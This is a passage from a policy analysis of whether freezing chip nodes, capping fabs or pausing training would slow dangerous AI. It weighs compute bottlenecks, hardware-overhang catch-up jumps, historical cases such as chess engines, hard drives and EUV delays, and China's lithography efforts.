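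AI also seems to be having a growing effect on research. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research, Claude models from 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently finds these systems useful, but automated researchers use chips that are also needed for their experiments.

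METR asked AI systems to speed up the training of a small language model and tested how their progress changed as they spent more. The systems found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while human contributors kept finding more. Easy improvements may run out faster than AI gets better at finding hard ones.

Whether the loop could run without new chips depends on how well research labour can replace the compute used for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra chips. When it is above one, enough extra labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute.

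In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how readily labour can replace compute. Their basic model implied that substitution is easy, but the estimate fell to about zero when they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. The data were thin, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The evidence is consistent with a chip freeze either stopping the feedback loop or hardly affecting it.

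Until AI can do every part of research, human labour limits the loop too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an upper bound on research capacity even with unlimited effective compute:

research capacity ≤ human labour ÷ (1 − share of research automated)^(1/(1−s))

The parameter s, which lies between zero and one, measures how easily more work on one research task can replace work on another. If AI can do 90% of research and s is close to zero, research output is limited to ten times what humans could do alone. If s is 0.5, the limit is 100 times. The limit disappears once AI can do all of the research. Restraining chip progress would add little to this human bottleneck and would matter most after the bottleneck was gone.

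Epoch AI reports that, after its review of the evidence, Ho considers a runaway loop less likely than before because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. He still sees about a 15% chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude within a year of full automation. One reason to doubt the bottleneck is that AI might build better training data and practice tasks without much more compute. If it can, a node freeze that cuts compute by a factor of two or three after five years would be trivial compared with the software gains.

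### When existing chips are enough

The case for freezing new chips depends on dangerous AI needing more hardware than people already have. Berglas worried in 2008 that existing computers might be enough. Algorithmic progress makes this problem worse every year by reducing the hardware needed, even if no one makes another chip.

How long that takes depends on how far away dangerous AI is today. If it needs K times the compute of today's largest training run, and algorithms cut the requirement by a constant factor each year, then:

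years until today's hardware is enough = ln K ÷ ln(yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency)

| Compute needed with today's methods | Gain of 2x a year | Gain of 3x a year | Gain of 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's largest run | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

These figures assume that algorithms keep improving on fixed hardware. If most gains depend on scale, the wait would be much longer and might never end. Nobody knows K either. It could already be below 1, in which case the hardware for dangerous AI exists and only the methods are missing.

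Once someone has built a dangerous system, the catch-up rate determines how soon others could build one with fewer chips. At MIRI's overall guess of 20-fold a year, the number of chips needed would fall from 25,000 to about 100 in less than two years, instead of five years at threefold. A freeze on production would not stop someone from using 100 chips they already have.

Governments could set a lower limit and apply it to existing hardware. According to *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a short forum post, MIRI has suggested restricting chips made on 28-nanometre or newer processes, or hardware that performs more than 15,840 trillion operations per second. That is about the combined peak speed of 50 of the A100 chips that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. Even this limit might be too high. The post shares the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the researcher Steve Byrnes that a high-end personal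 computer could probably run AI as generally capable as a person. If that is right, a limit on hardware might not stop people from running a copy of such a system at home, though training one would take far more compute.

The post also argues that a stricter limit could be more dangerous than a looser one. An AI that reliably avoids harming people probably needs more computing power than one that doesn't, because it has more to work out. A limit between the two requirements would permit only the harmful kind. A reader replied that the chance of building a safe system by luck is negligible, so the gap makes no difference. The argument therefore matters only if developers have a real chance of making AI safe. If they do, it is a reason not to assume that less hardware is always better.

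The stock of chips would keep growing under the general restraints that people propose. AI companies are on course to have about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, after adding about 25 million during the year. If fabs repeated that output every year, the stock would roughly quadruple to 165 million after five years, before subtracting chips that wear out. If algorithms also improved threefold a year regardless of hardware, effective compute would grow about a thousandfold over the same period. A cap on production could then delay dangerous AI only if it were still a very long way off.

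## Whether delayed hardware leads to a faster jump later

A freeze on chip progress would probably end eventually. If AI then jumped to where it would have been without the freeze, the delay would disappear, and people would have less time to adjust to each new system before the next arrived. Critics of slowing AI often call this problem "hardware overhang", but they use the term for two situations with nearly opposite implications for chip policy.

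A hardware overhang forms when AI development pauses or falls behind while chips keep improving. Compute accumulates, and developers can use it all at once when AI development resumes. Slowing chip progress makes an overhang smaller because less compute accumulates, so overhang is not an objection to slowing chips in general. The objection that does apply is a catch-up jump, which happens when governments hold back chips while AI development continues, and the postponed chip advances later enter production together.

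### Where the idea of an overhang came from

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), an early account of the overhang, replied to a popular forecast. As the paper describes it, the forecast was that cheap computers would soon have more processing power than the human brain, the software would follow within about two decades, and human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

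Shulman and Sandberg doubted that software would follow so reliably. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, points out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Perhaps progress depended on rare insights that extra researchers could not speed up. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot beat a thousand people working for ten, because researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

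If hardware is the last missing piece, the first human-level AI will need about the biggest computer anyone can afford. Its makers will have little computing power left for extra copies, so AI can improve only about as fast as hardware does. If software is the last missing piece, computers will already be much more powerful than the AI needs, and its makers can immediately run many copies, or a few very fast ones. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that the transition to human-level AI should be fairly gradual if it comes early and abrupt if it comes late.

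The size of the overhang depends on how late the software is and how fast chips improve in the meantime:

copies for the price of one = (yearly gain in price-performance)^(years the software is late)

If chips improve 1.4x a year and the software arrives ten years after the hardware is good enough to run it, its makers can run 29 copies for what one would have cost at the start of that delay. After a twenty-year delay, they can run 837. If chips improve only 1.2x a year, the numbers fall to 6 and 38. Sandberg listed deliberately slowing Moore's law among the precautions society might want against a late breakthrough, though he wondered who would want to do it.

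Salamon (2011) used similar reasoning to explain why AI might advance quickly after reaching human level, and developed it with Luke Muehlhauser in a chapter published in 2012. Human brains run at a fixed speed, but people can copy software and move it to any available hardware. If software is the bottleneck, then by the time someone writes it, there may be enough hardware to run AI at far more than human speed.

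Today's AI only partly fits this picture. Developers train their leading systems on about as much hardware as they can get, so there is no vast stock of idle chips for better software to use. But a system takes much more compute to train than to run. If a developer needs 25,000 chips to train a system and 100 to run each copy, it can start 250 copies as soon as training ends. This overhang arises even without a pause, and it would be smaller if there were fewer chips.

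### Starting early to avoid an overhang

By 2023, the overhang had become an argument for developing advanced AI sooner. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought it safest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He thought an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang", so later improvement would be slower and people would have more time to solve safety problems.

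This argument supports building AI while chips are scarce. It gives no reason to make chips plentiful, yet Altman soon sought an enormous sum for new chip factories. *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety*, a forum post, points out this conflict. Its writer later commented that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

Two thought experiments in the discussion under *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* help distinguish an overhang from a delay. In the first, every field makes a century of progress tonight. Extremely powerful AI would exist tomorrow, so speeding up everything cannot make the transition gradual. In the second, everyone on Earth hibernates for twenty years. AI development would then resume at the same pace, so delaying everything cannot make the transition more abrupt.

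The transition to advanced AI is abrupt when one input advances much faster than another that is holding AI back. If compute is the scarcest input, making more chips removes the constraint that keeps the transition slow.

One commenter defended the chip plans because the new chips would be specialised. If investors ignored AI for another twenty years while the cost of computing halved every two to three years, $7 trillion worth of computing would then cost $27 billion, and somebody could suddenly build a very powerful system on ordinary hardware. If developers instead used chips built for today's AI models straight away, they could notice dangers as they scaled up, and the chips might be unable to run a very different kind of AI. But this defence depends on the chips being too specialised for a new type of AI to use, and new fabs could presumably switch to more flexible designs if buyers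 wanted them.

In Altman's post, OpenAI also suggested that leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows. This could itself produce an overhang, because unused compute would accumulate if fabs kept making chips at the usual pace. Another commenter feared that capping training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for a decade or longer would make it easy for a rogue developer to suddenly build a system far more powerful than anyone else's. Slower chip production would reduce that danger, so it would work well alongside a limit on training, as in the pause that Christiano favoured for a more united world.

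### How large a catch-up jump would be

Suppose governments stop chips from improving for five years but researchers keep developing new ones. The speed of the chips in the largest training runs has been rising about 1.4x a year, so the backlog after five years would be 1.4⁵, or 5.4x. Training compute as a whole has been growing fivefold a year, which gives:

years of growth in the backlog = ln(backlog) ÷ ln(yearly growth in training compute)

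ln 5.4 ÷ ln 5 = 1.05

If all the postponed progress arrived at once, training compute would increase by about as much as it recently has in an ordinary year.

Freezing only the node would leave a smaller backlog, because chip designers would have kept improving their designs on the old processes. Based on the earlier estimates of the node's contribution, after five years a dollar would buy 1.8 to 3.2 times as much compute without the freeze as with it. That difference equals only 4 to 9 months of recent growth.

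The postponed chips would also take time to spread, just as most AI chips are only now moving to a process that dates from 2022. Developers would still own their older chips. If the computing power sold each year kept growing 2.5-fold and every new chip used the newest process from the first day, the total stock of computing power would end the first year 1.5 to 2.3 times as large as it would have been without the catch-up, rather than 1.8 to 3.2 times.

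Chipmakers would also have lost practice. *Slowing Moore's Law* describes the experience curve, a pattern found in dozens of industries, in which a product gets cheaper or better as its makers produce more of it. During a node freeze, researchers might work out how to build a smaller transistor, but chipmakers would not learn to make billions of them cheaply. They would have to do much of that learning after the freeze ended.

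A catch-up spread over about three years is therefore more realistic. If time horizon growth stays proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, AI would progress 12% to 24% faster than usual during those years, or 37% to 72% faster for one year if the whole backlog somehow arrived in that year. These accelerations are noticeable, but METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has already sped up by about 90% since October 2025 without a preceding freeze.

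The jump would matter more if spending slowed. If training compute were growing only threefold a year when the freeze ended, the same backlog would equal 6 to 13 months of growth. But the freeze would also have delayed AI longer. By itself, catching up can at most bring AI to where it would have been without the freeze.

### Who keeps paying for research

The backlog forms only if someone keeps developing chips that no one is allowed to make. Companies pay for chip research because they expect to sell what they develop, and the research is expensive. Branwen cites an estimate that the semiconductor industry spent about $30 billion, or 17% of its revenue, on research and development in 2009.

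If research stopped along with production of new nodes, there would be almost no backlog of improvements to release. Progress would resume at its usual pace from where it stopped, and AI would stay behind its old path by the full delay the freeze had caused. If research continued at half its usual pace, the backlog after five years would be a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, or about 2 to 4 months of growth.

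The size of the jump could therefore depend on how governments announce the freeze. Companies would have a strong incentive to prepare new processes if governments promised to end it on a fixed date, but preparing would be a much worse investment if there were no end date or if the end depended on progress in AI safety. Some research would continue anyway, because universities would carry on and a few companies would gamble on the freeze ending early.

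A cap on fab capacity leaves a backlog of unbuilt factories but little unused knowledge, because designs and processes can keep improving under the cap. After five years, AI compute production would be a third to a half of what it would otherwise have been. Making up that shortfall would require building and equipping fabs, which takes years. The jump would be much quicker if companies could put up the buildings during the cap and only had to leave them idle.

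### Pausing training while chips continue

Pausing AI training while chip production continued would allow a much larger jump later than slowing hardware would. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 98 times as large after five years. A developer with the same share of the stock could then train with about 98 times as much compute, equal to nearly three years of growth in training compute at the recent rate.

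That growth rate may be too high, since companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models with them. But they would still need chips to run existing models, and running models already accounts for most AI computing. Even if fabs only repeated their 2026 output every year, the stock of chips would quadruple.

| Five-year restraint | Gain in compute available when it ends | Equivalent at recent growth in training compute |
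|---|---|---|
| Node freeze, with research stopped | Close to none | Close to none |
| Node freeze, with research continuing | 1.8x to 3.2x | 4–9 months |
| Freeze on all chip improvement, with research continuing | 5.4x | 13 months |
| Training pause, with chip output steady at its 2026 level | 4x | 10 months |
| Training pause, with the chip stock growing 2.5x a year | 98x | 34 months |

The gains would also arrive sooner after a training pause than after a node freeze. The chips would already be in data centres with power and cooling, so developers could move them from serving customers to training within weeks. After a node freeze, the new chips would still have to be made and installed. New data centres take about two years to build, though developers could put some of the new chips into existing ones and get more computing from the same electricity.

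Developers would also have better algorithms after the pause if researchers could keep improving them with small experiments. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, algorithms would be 243 times as efficient after five years. Together with 98 times as much compute, that would give developers nearly 24,000 times as much effective compute as they had for their last run. Effective compute would normally grow 15-fold a year, so this is about 3.7 years of progress, available as soon as they could complete a large training run. Much less progress would be available if the best algorithms come from large experiments or prove better only at large scale.

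In a chip freeze, by contrast, developers would use most new algorithms as they found them, except those that help only with more compute than the freeze allows. Under Cunningham and colleagues' equation for scale-dependent gains, a threefold rise in compute after the freeze could raise capability ninefold, because it would also make those unused algorithms useful. Ordinary growth follows the same equation, so a normal fivefold rise in compute would raise capability 25-fold. The backlog therefore still represents the same number of months of normal growth.

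Unspent money follows a similar pattern. Under a node freeze, developers can spend all they have on the chips that fabs still make, and would probably spend more than usual to make up for worse hardware. Under a cap on fabs, they might pay very high prices, leaving chipmakers with large profits to invest in construction once the cap ended. A training pause would leave developers with years of unspent training budgets. Because they could use this money to outbid other users for existing chips, it would be far more useful for a sudden jump than money that must first pay for a factory.

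### Evidence from chess, other technologies and hard drives

No government has ever frozen chip nodes for years and then released them, so any evidence about catch-up has to come from looser comparisons.

Chess shows how much more old hardware could have done with better software. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 special chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a forum user called hippke asked how little computing power a modern program would have needed to play as well. He ran 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs of its kind, played slowed-down versions of itself and several older programs. He then matched the number of positions Stockfish searched to the speeds of historical processors.

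Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second, and a 486 desktop processor from 1994 could run 70 million. With the right software, an ordinary computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. The follow-up *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that Stockfish's rating was still around 3,000 on a common desktop from 1997. At its largest, the overhang was slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

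The advantage shrank on very slow machines, where no program can do much. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on old hardware, and some old computers may be unable to run such a program. The experiment also held memory constant, which may be unrealistic for the oldest machines.

These results weaken the case for a chip freeze because they show that the chips people already own may become much more capable. But they are not evidence of a catch-up jump, because programmers found the improvements over about two decades, testing them on ever faster computers. The experiment does not show that they could have written Stockfish in 1994.

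In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) considered a five-year worldwide ban on AI progress during which hardware keeps improving. The worry is that developers would train far larger systems as soon as the ban ended. Safety researchers would then have less time with the most advanced models, so it might be better not to pause at all. Heninger looked for similar jumps after pauses in other technologies that depend on one very important input, as vehicles depend on engines, and concluded that there were no good examples.

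The closest case to an overhang was the land speed record. It showed some catch-up, but the faster growth didn't last, and few people put much effort into that technology. Another candidate, from the discussion of Heninger's post, was the US Navy between the world wars. Its growth looked a little like an overhang, but no other great power's navy showed the same pattern, and the size of a navy depends more on the international situation than on technology.

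The search is mildly reassuring for people who want to pause AI, but AI may differ from those other technologies. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog suggested that most of them were held back by the need for research on the technology itself, so better inputs could not produce a sudden jump. AI may be held back by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during the pause. The search is also weak evidence about a chip freeze, since it was limited to cases in which the input kept improving while the finished product stood still.

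Hard drives are a closer match. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit a region that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Before the floods, the price of storage was supposed to halve every year, a trend known as Kryder's law. Engineers elsewhere could keep improving drives while the flooded factories recovered, so one might have expected prices to fall unusually fast afterwards. Branwen tracked prices to see whether they did.

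In August 2012, the cheapest 3-terabyte drive cost $150, or 20 gigabytes per dollar. Branwen predicted that storage would improve at the old rate from there, without any catch-up, and reach 79 gigabytes per dollar by August 2014, but it reached only 33.

His prediction was probably too demanding, because prices may not have been halving every year before the floods. Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in large numbers, had its cost per gigabyte fall by only 45% in the two years to January 2011. At that rate, 20 gigabytes per dollar in 2012 would have become 36 in 2014, close to the actual figure. The comparison mixes Backblaze's average costs with the cheapest shop prices, but it suggests that storage went back to improving at roughly its old pace.

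Either way, storage didn't catch up. Branwen had bought a drive in March 2011 at 29 gigabytes per dollar, so storage per dollar had improved by only about 12% in nearly three and a half years. Even at Backblaze's slower rate, it should have reached about 82 gigabytes per dollar in that time. The industry was roughly three years behind, although shipments had recovered within about a year of the floods.

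The floods were one of several causes. Mergers had reduced the industry to three manufacturers, which had less reason to undercut one another, and two of them were busy absorbing companies they had bought. Customers were also moving from desktop computers to tablets. Backblaze's storage costs fell by only 26% between January 2015 and January 2017, a slow decline that the floods could hardly explain by then.

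The floods also temporarily shut factories, whereas a node freeze would leave them running, so the episode is better evidence about a cut in capacity than about a freeze. It shows that an industry can lose several years of progress and not get them back quickly, but not how fast chipmakers would introduce a finished process that the law had kept off the market.

### Replies to the objection

Some people who want to stop AI development reject the idea of racing to avoid an overhang. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that keeping AI short of compute doesn't guarantee gradual change. An AI that needs a large share of the world's computers might still be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and thousands of faster AIs could soon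 follow. There is a lot of room for such improvements, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb.

They compare this to the arrival of human intelligence, which developed gradually by human standards but too fast for other animals to adapt. They also deny that building a series of more capable systems would teach people how to build safe ones. Developers grow AI through training and do not know how to make it care about what its developers want. Racing would therefore use up the time that safety research needs.

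This is a good reply to the argument for starting early. If safety research is years behind, it makes little sense to give up those years for a somewhat smoother transition. The catch-up jump, at 4 to 9 months of extra growth, is also small compared with the changes that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from AI itself. But the reply doesn't show that a chip freeze would provide the missing years, so someone who accepts all of it could still think that a node freeze does too little to be worth the trouble.

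Governments could also avoid a sudden jump by ending the freeze gradually. If they released five years of postponed node improvements over the following five years, AI would progress only 7% to 14% faster than usual, the same amount by which the freeze had slowed it. Governments that could enforce the freeze should be able to enforce this too. But a freeze may end because a new government abandons it or a rival starts to cheat, and then nobody could arrange a gradual release.

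A more radical plan, such as Krueger's, would leave no industry ready to jump ahead when the ban was lifted. If the advanced fabs had closed, their equipment was gone and the engineers had found other work, companies would have to recreate interdependent suppliers and skills before they could produce anything. Every stage would also be expensive at first, because costs on the experience curve fall as production accumulates. Compute would therefore return gradually, although rebuilding would probably be faster than the original development because people would know that it could be done and would still have many of the documents.

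Dismantling the supply chain would prevent delayed chips from arriving all at once, but algorithms could keep improving while the factories were gone. If they became three times as efficient each year on fixed hardware, each operation would be about 59,000 times as useful after ten years. Even a small supply of new chips could then do as much as a far larger supply could before. A group that had hidden some old chips would have an even bigger advantage, because it could use the new methods before the rest of the world had any hardware to run them on.

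### When the objection succeeds

Whether a catch-up jump does harm depends on when dangerous AI would arrive. If it arrives during the freeze, the jump comes too late to matter. At the pace that METR measured in November 2026, AI would reach a time horizon of ten work-years in under three years. If that is roughly the dangerous level, a five-year freeze that began today would still be in force when AI reached it, and the later jump would not cancel any delay the freeze had caused, though that delay would be only a matter of months.

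If dangerous AI is much further off, chipmakers finish catching up before it arrives. The freeze then wastes money but causes no lasting delay and doesn't speed up the last stage of progress toward dangerous AI.

The objection is most serious when dangerous AI arrives soon after the freeze ends. Suppose the catch-up period includes what would normally be the last year of progress before AI reaches the dangerous level. If the backlog arrives over three years, that year's progress takes about 10 or 11 months. If the backlog arrives within one year, it takes 7 to 9 months. Researchers would have gained time during the freeze, when systems were weaker, but lost time with the systems most like the dangerous one. If those later months are more valuable for safety research, a freeze that ends shortly before dangerous AI arrives could be worse than no freeze.

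Hardware can jump ahead after a delay only if companies continue their research at close to full strength during the delay, fabs can use the results quickly, and customers have the money and electricity for many new chips at once. A node freeze with a fixed end date comes closest to meeting these conditions, especially if governments allow companies to practise on pilot production lines. A cap on fab capacity is much less likely to produce a sudden jump, and a freeze that also stops research could hardly produce one.

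AI that can do its own research would change these estimates. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a runaway loop of AI improving AI software is plausible even on fixed hardware. If one started during a freeze, its effect would be far larger than any later gain from new chips. If only a shortage of compute had prevented the loop, even a twofold or threefold gain in hardware might start it, and comparing the backlog with months of ordinary growth would badly understate the danger.

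## Who could impose the restraint, and how soon it would take effect

A freeze on chips needs governments with authority over the industry, and an industry that cannot easily move out of their reach. Rising costs have made such a move harder. According to *Slowing Moore's Law*, a fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, while TSMC's factory for a "1nm" process in 2028 will cost more than $32 billion, a doubling about every seven years before adjusting for inflation. Few companies can keep affording this. About 20 manufacturers made chips at 130 nanometres, but only five did at 22 or 20, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now compete at the leading edge.

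### Where the supply chain narrows

EUV lithography is the most concentrated step in the chip supply chain, because ASML has no competitor. The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports that ASML makes only about 70 EUV machines a year, at $200–300 million each. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for mirrors that take months to make and align. Dean puts TSMC's share of its market at about 90% and SK Hynix's share of high-bandwidth memory at about 60%. Samsung and Micron make the rest of that memory.

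| What a restraint could limit | Main companies | Governments with authority | Powers they already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, Zeiss | Netherlands, Germany, United States | Export licences |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Export licences |
| Leading-edge fabs | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Building permits, power and water supply, subsidies |
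| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Building permits, subsidies, export licences |

The Dutch export licence comes closest to a single point of control, because nearly all EUV machines are exported from the European Union. Machines for Intel's factory in Ireland are an exception. The United States also has leverage over ASML, because it claims authority over some foreign tools that contain American technology, and ASML's light sources come from Cymer, a Californian company ASML bought in 2013.

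However, governments created these powers for other purposes. Export controls keep technology away from particular countries, and a Dutch minister would probably need a new law to block machine shipments to Taiwan in order to slow progress everywhere. A planning authority can reject a fab over its water use, but not over how advanced its chips would be. Subsidies are more flexible. Companies that take money under the US CHIPS Act of 2022 must already agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years, so a government could attach a broader limit to future grants. But a company that can fund its own fab could turn the grant down.

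### From a decision to fewer chips

A new fab takes about two to three years to build in Taiwan and longer elsewhere. The owner must then install and test the machines and raise output, which can take another year. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and did not begin volume production there until late 2024. Once a fab is running, a wafer spends several months in it before workers package the chips and install them in a data centre.

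The table assumes that governments adopt a restraint in January 2027 and that finished chips reach data centres half a year after their wafers enter the fab. It also assumes that the restraint then cuts the supply of new AI compute by a quarter. Without the restraint, the stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Restraint adopted in January 2027 | When data centres first miss the chips | How far AI compute is behind at the end of 2029 |
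|---|---|---|
| Cut the output of existing fabs | Mid-2027 | 3 months |
| Stop deliveries of EUV machines | First half of 2028 | Up to 3 months |
| Forbid work on new fabs | Mid-2029 to mid-2030 | 0 to 1 month |
| Forbid processes newer than 2 nanometres | 2028 to 2031 | 0 to 3 months |

The range for new processes is wide because AI chips may not use a process until years after it is ready.

A cut of a quarter is also a high estimate for the first years, since AI companies can buy wafers that would otherwise go to other customers. Halving the supply of new AI compute from mid-2027 would cause a larger delay, leaving the total stock at the end of 2029 about eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. But governments would have to shut down working factories, or at least stop them from supplying AI customers, and few proposals for slowing chip progress go that far.

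Stopping ASML from servicing its machines would also work quickly, because fabs need its engineers and spare parts. It would have the same political problem as closing the fabs, since production would fall for everybody who uses them.

### The argument that fab policy comes too late

These delays support an argument against relying on fab policy. If AI takes off before about 2028, the chips that matter will come from existing fabs, so decisions about new ones are irrelevant. If AI instead develops gradually, adding perhaps 1–5% to yearly economic growth by 2030, fab policy has time to work but achieves little, because chips will tend to go where they are most valuable and the countries that use AI well will benefit most, whoever makes the hardware.

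People have made this argument about national competition, where the aim is to keep chip production in the West. Only its first half applies to a policy meant to slow everyone. If AI develops gradually, a worldwide cap on fabs would reduce the total number of chips, and countries could not make up the shortfall through trade.

Dividing restraints into fast and slow also leaves out the years in between. A limit on selling AI chips can start to affect AI systems in about two years, while a limit on chipmaking tools takes about five. If both began in 2027, the chip limit would start to affect AI systems in about 2029 and the tool limit in about 2032. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2035 could reasonably want both, but someone who expects it in 2029 would have little reason to pursue the tool limit, which would take effect too late.

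If AI reaches a time horizon of ten work-years in mid-2029, as the latest pace measured by METR implies, a ban on new fabs adopted next month would have almost no effect before then. The ban would be more useful if AI took longer, but in that time better algorithms could reduce the hardware needed and China could build its own supply chain.

### Three delays in chipmaking

The industry has already had long delays that no government ordered. The largest was in EUV lithography, which chipmakers once hoped to use in the mid-2000s, but the light was far too weak to expose wafers at a useful rate. ASML's early demonstration machines had sources of about 10 watts in 2007, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. In 2012, Cymer's sources still delivered at most 11 watts while exposing wafers. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* reports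 that ASML's customers have used 250-watt sources in volume production since 2018.

Growth in AI compute did not visibly slow while EUV lithography was delayed by more than ten years. Fabs kept using older DUV machines and exposed the same layer several times to print finer patterns. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process worked this way, and Nvidia used it for the A100. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s, which were made without EUV.

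Intel planned to introduce its 10-nanometre process around 2016 but reached volume production only in 2019. The delay hurt Intel's processors, but Nvidia bought its best AI chips from TSMC, which kept advancing. Intel's delay is therefore weak evidence of what would happen under a restraint that bound all chipmakers.

The third case was a plan for larger wafers. In 2008, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for wafers 450 mm across, with 2.25 times the area of the usual 300 mm ones, so that each wafer would produce more chips. ASML paused its work on the machines for them in 2013, and the industry later gave up the plan. AI developers got their extra chips by paying for more 300 mm wafers.

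These cases are weak evidence for anything more precise, because nobody knows how much compute AI developers would have had if EUV had arrived on time. If newer nodes supply only 7% to 14% of the growth in training compute, even a real loss would be hard to detect while spending is growing so fast. Companies could also work around the delays. A ban on EUV machines would not have stopped the A100, but a ban on 7-nanometre chips would have. Governments that want to hold back a process therefore have to restrict the process itself or every tool that can produce it.

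### China without EUV

Export controls on China are a longer test of deliberate restraint. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML has been unable to sell them there since 2019. In 2023 the Dutch government extended the controls to the best DUV machines. Chinese companies bought as many of the types still allowed as they could. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

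SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses some of them to make AI processors for Huawei. Only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. Each wafer also takes more steps. An anonymous industry expert quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* estimates that 5- to 7-nanometre chips cost several times as much to make without EUV. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools.

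The controls have worked well in manufacturing. Most of China's advanced production is still at about 7 nanometres, according to The Korea Herald. TSMC reached that level in 2018, so by that measure China is about eight years behind.

Chinese AI is much less than eight years behind, partly because its developers have bought, rented and smuggled foreign chips. Dean estimated that China used about 14% of the world's AI compute in late 2024 and expected Chinese chips to be about three years behind Nvidia's. A worldwide restraint would slow AI developers more, because they would have no foreign supply to fall back on. But better design and algorithms also account for part of Chinese AI's smaller lag, and these would remain available.

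### What China has built instead

The controls also gave China a strong reason to make its own tools. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chipmaking-tool purchases rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Soha cites a Bernstein forecast that the share will reach 52% in 2028.

China's progress in lithography has been slower. According to the expert in The Insider, the Chinese company SMEE spent about ten years promising a DUV machine for 28-nanometre chips within six months, but the most advanced machine it mass-produced was for 90-nanometre chips. In July 2026, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from SMEE and others began making more advanced DUV machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that this company, Shanghai Aishengna, had delivered its first five. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown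 immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* gives a target of roughly 20 for 2027 but notes that the machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's.

*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at 130 machines a year. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need 17 years to replace the DUV machines that Chinese fabs already have.

China has also built an EUV prototype in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. According to a Reuters investigation that Jacobs relays in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the machine was complete in early 2025 and could produce EUV light, but had made no working chips. Former ASML engineers helped build it, using parts from older machines. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. One of the main obstacles is getting mirrors as accurate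 as Zeiss's.

In October 2026, the startup Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source of about 15 watts and promised a commercial version in three to five years. However, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that outside experts doubt China will have a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that the publicity is partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

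ASML's history gives a rough check on these dates. ASML took about 11 years to get from 10 watts to the 250-watt sources that fabs used in volume production. If Chinese engineers needed as long from 15 watts, they would reach 250 watts in about 2037. They could be faster, because they know that the method works and have old machines to copy. But Langdao seems to measure its light where it is created, before some of it is lost at the mirrors, so its source is probably weaker than the comparison implies. It is plausible both that a prototype will make working chips by 2030 and that useful production won't begin until well into the 2030s.

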